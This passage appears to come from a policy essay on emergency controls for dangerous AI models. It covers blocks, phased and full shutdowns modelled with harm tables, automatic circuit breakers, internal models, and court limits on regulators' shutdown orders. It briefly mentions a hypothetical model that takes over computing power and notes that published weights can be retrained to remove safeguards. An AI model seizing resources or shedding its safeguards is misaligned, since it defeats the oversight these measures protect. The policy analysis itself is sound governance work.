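The block is best here, and the hospital network doesn't notice it. The phased stop results in less harm than the full stop because it gives the hospital network time to move to its backup. It also helps that the developer can tell the hospital network's accounts from the others. If everybody had kept the model for the three days, the attacks alone would have done 30 units of harm, and the phased stop's total would have been 58 instead of 37.

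The ranking changes if the flaw is more dangerous.

| Total harm over ten days | Flaw does 10 a day | Flaw does 50 a day | Flaw does 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Block on security code | 20 | 60 | 210 |
| 72-hour phased stop | 37 | 49 | 94 |

The block is best up to about 34 units a day, the phased stop from there to 120, and the full stop above that. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends making a measure available when the harm is roughly as large as the damage the measure itself would do. Combining measures can change the result again. The hospital network doesn't need security code, so the developer could block that too during the three days. If the filter again stopped nine attacks in ten, the total harm under the phased stop would be only 40 units, even at 200 a day.

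If the hospital network has rehearsed with its backup and can switch at once, it suffers 2 units of harm a day from the start, or 20 in all. The full stop then causes 40 units of harm instead of 70, and the three days' grace is no longer worthwhile. The block is still best for a flaw that does less than 30 units of harm a day, and an immediate full stop is best for anything worse.

Preparing the hospital network also changes what the developer expects the regulator to do if it refuses a block. A block needs the developer's cooperation because only the developer can install the filter. If it refuses, the regulator has to choose between a full stop and doing nothing. A stop is worthwhile only if the flaw does more than 7 units of harm a day when the network is unprepared, or more than 4 when it is prepared. If the flaw does 5 units a day, the developer can safely refuse when the network is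 unprepared, but not when it is prepared. The block and the less disruptive shutdown therefore work best together, because the regulator would rather use the block and the developer has a reason to install the filter.

Keeping a backup ready saves 30 units each time a full stop happens. If staffing it costs 5 units a year, it pays for itself only if there is a stop at least every six years. But a believable threat of a stop can make the stop unnecessary, and then the spending looks like waste to whoever runs the hospital network. Most of the benefit also goes to other people, whom the attacks would have harmed. Both are reasons to require the backup by law and to help pay for it.

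The example also leaves out much of what hospital staff would have to do, including preserving records of what the model did, reaching their software supplier and continuing to treat patients by hand. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists all of these as parts of incident response. The software firm has a different problem, since it repairs the kind of security flaw that attackers look for. Covino and colleagues recommend that the federal government arrange special access to cyber-capable models for its agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure operators. The software firm could keep its security tools under a similar scheme if it passed the checks. But each exemption adds an account that attackers could steal. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, the developer removes a model from everyone, including its most trusted customers, because attackers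 could break into their accounts.

### Published weights, internal models and fast harm

None of these controls works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can then run a copy on a private machine, where no provider counts requests or checks identities, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Ansari concludes that governments would then have to control the hardware. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers keep control of access to dangerous models and look for other ways to let researchers study them. They also note that most large-scale use runs on cloud companies' computers, and that these companies could refuse to host a particular model. Refusal would limit businesses with many users, but it would not stop a criminal who runs the model privately on a few powerful chips.

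A model that only its developer uses has no customers, so limits on customers and a wind-down period don't apply. Stopping it hurts few outsiders, so a drastic measure should be easier to order. Finding out that something is wrong is harder, because no federal rule requires reports on internal models. Covino and colleagues recommend that the government's voluntary scheme for sharing models before release apply from the moment a company starts using a model internally. They also recommend standard ways to report risks and incidents. ARI would go further and apply its safety standards, examinations and emergency orders to internal use.

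Some harm happens too fast for people to tighten restrictions step by step. O'Brien and colleagues cite the firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of faulty trading software. They propose making some restrictions automatic. In the case of the model that takes over computing power, the service shuts down for all but essential customers when users reject more than 3% of its answers. The leader of the night shift can then order a full shutdown without waking the chief executive. Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. False alarms will cut off innocent users, so O'Brien and colleagues would set a low threshold for gentle responses such as filtering and a high one for a shutdown.

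### Abuse by governments

Measures that make a shutdown less harmful also make it easier to order for a bad reason. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality in June, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5 and the order would have done less damage. But the government would also have faced fewer complaints at home and could have kept foreigners out for longer. Identity checks that let a regulator spare hospitals could also help it cut off journalists or a political opponent.

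ARI responds by proposing that emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Only senior officials in named offices could issue an order, which could require a particular fix, a halt or a recall. Anthropic suggests that the regulator should normally have to sue, and only over violations listed in the law, so it couldn't act on its own opinion of a model's risk. The regulator would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a fast court review.

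These limits would stop a regulator from responding to a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the list of violations. ARI would allow more discretion and rely on the 72-hour limit to contain it. A government could still do a lot of damage in three days, or issue one order after another unless the law forbade it. Either proposal would improve on June's order, which came with no published standard and no deadline. But Commerce issued that order under export control law, and unless Congress explicitly removed that power in a new statute, officials could keep choosing whichever power had fewer safeguards.
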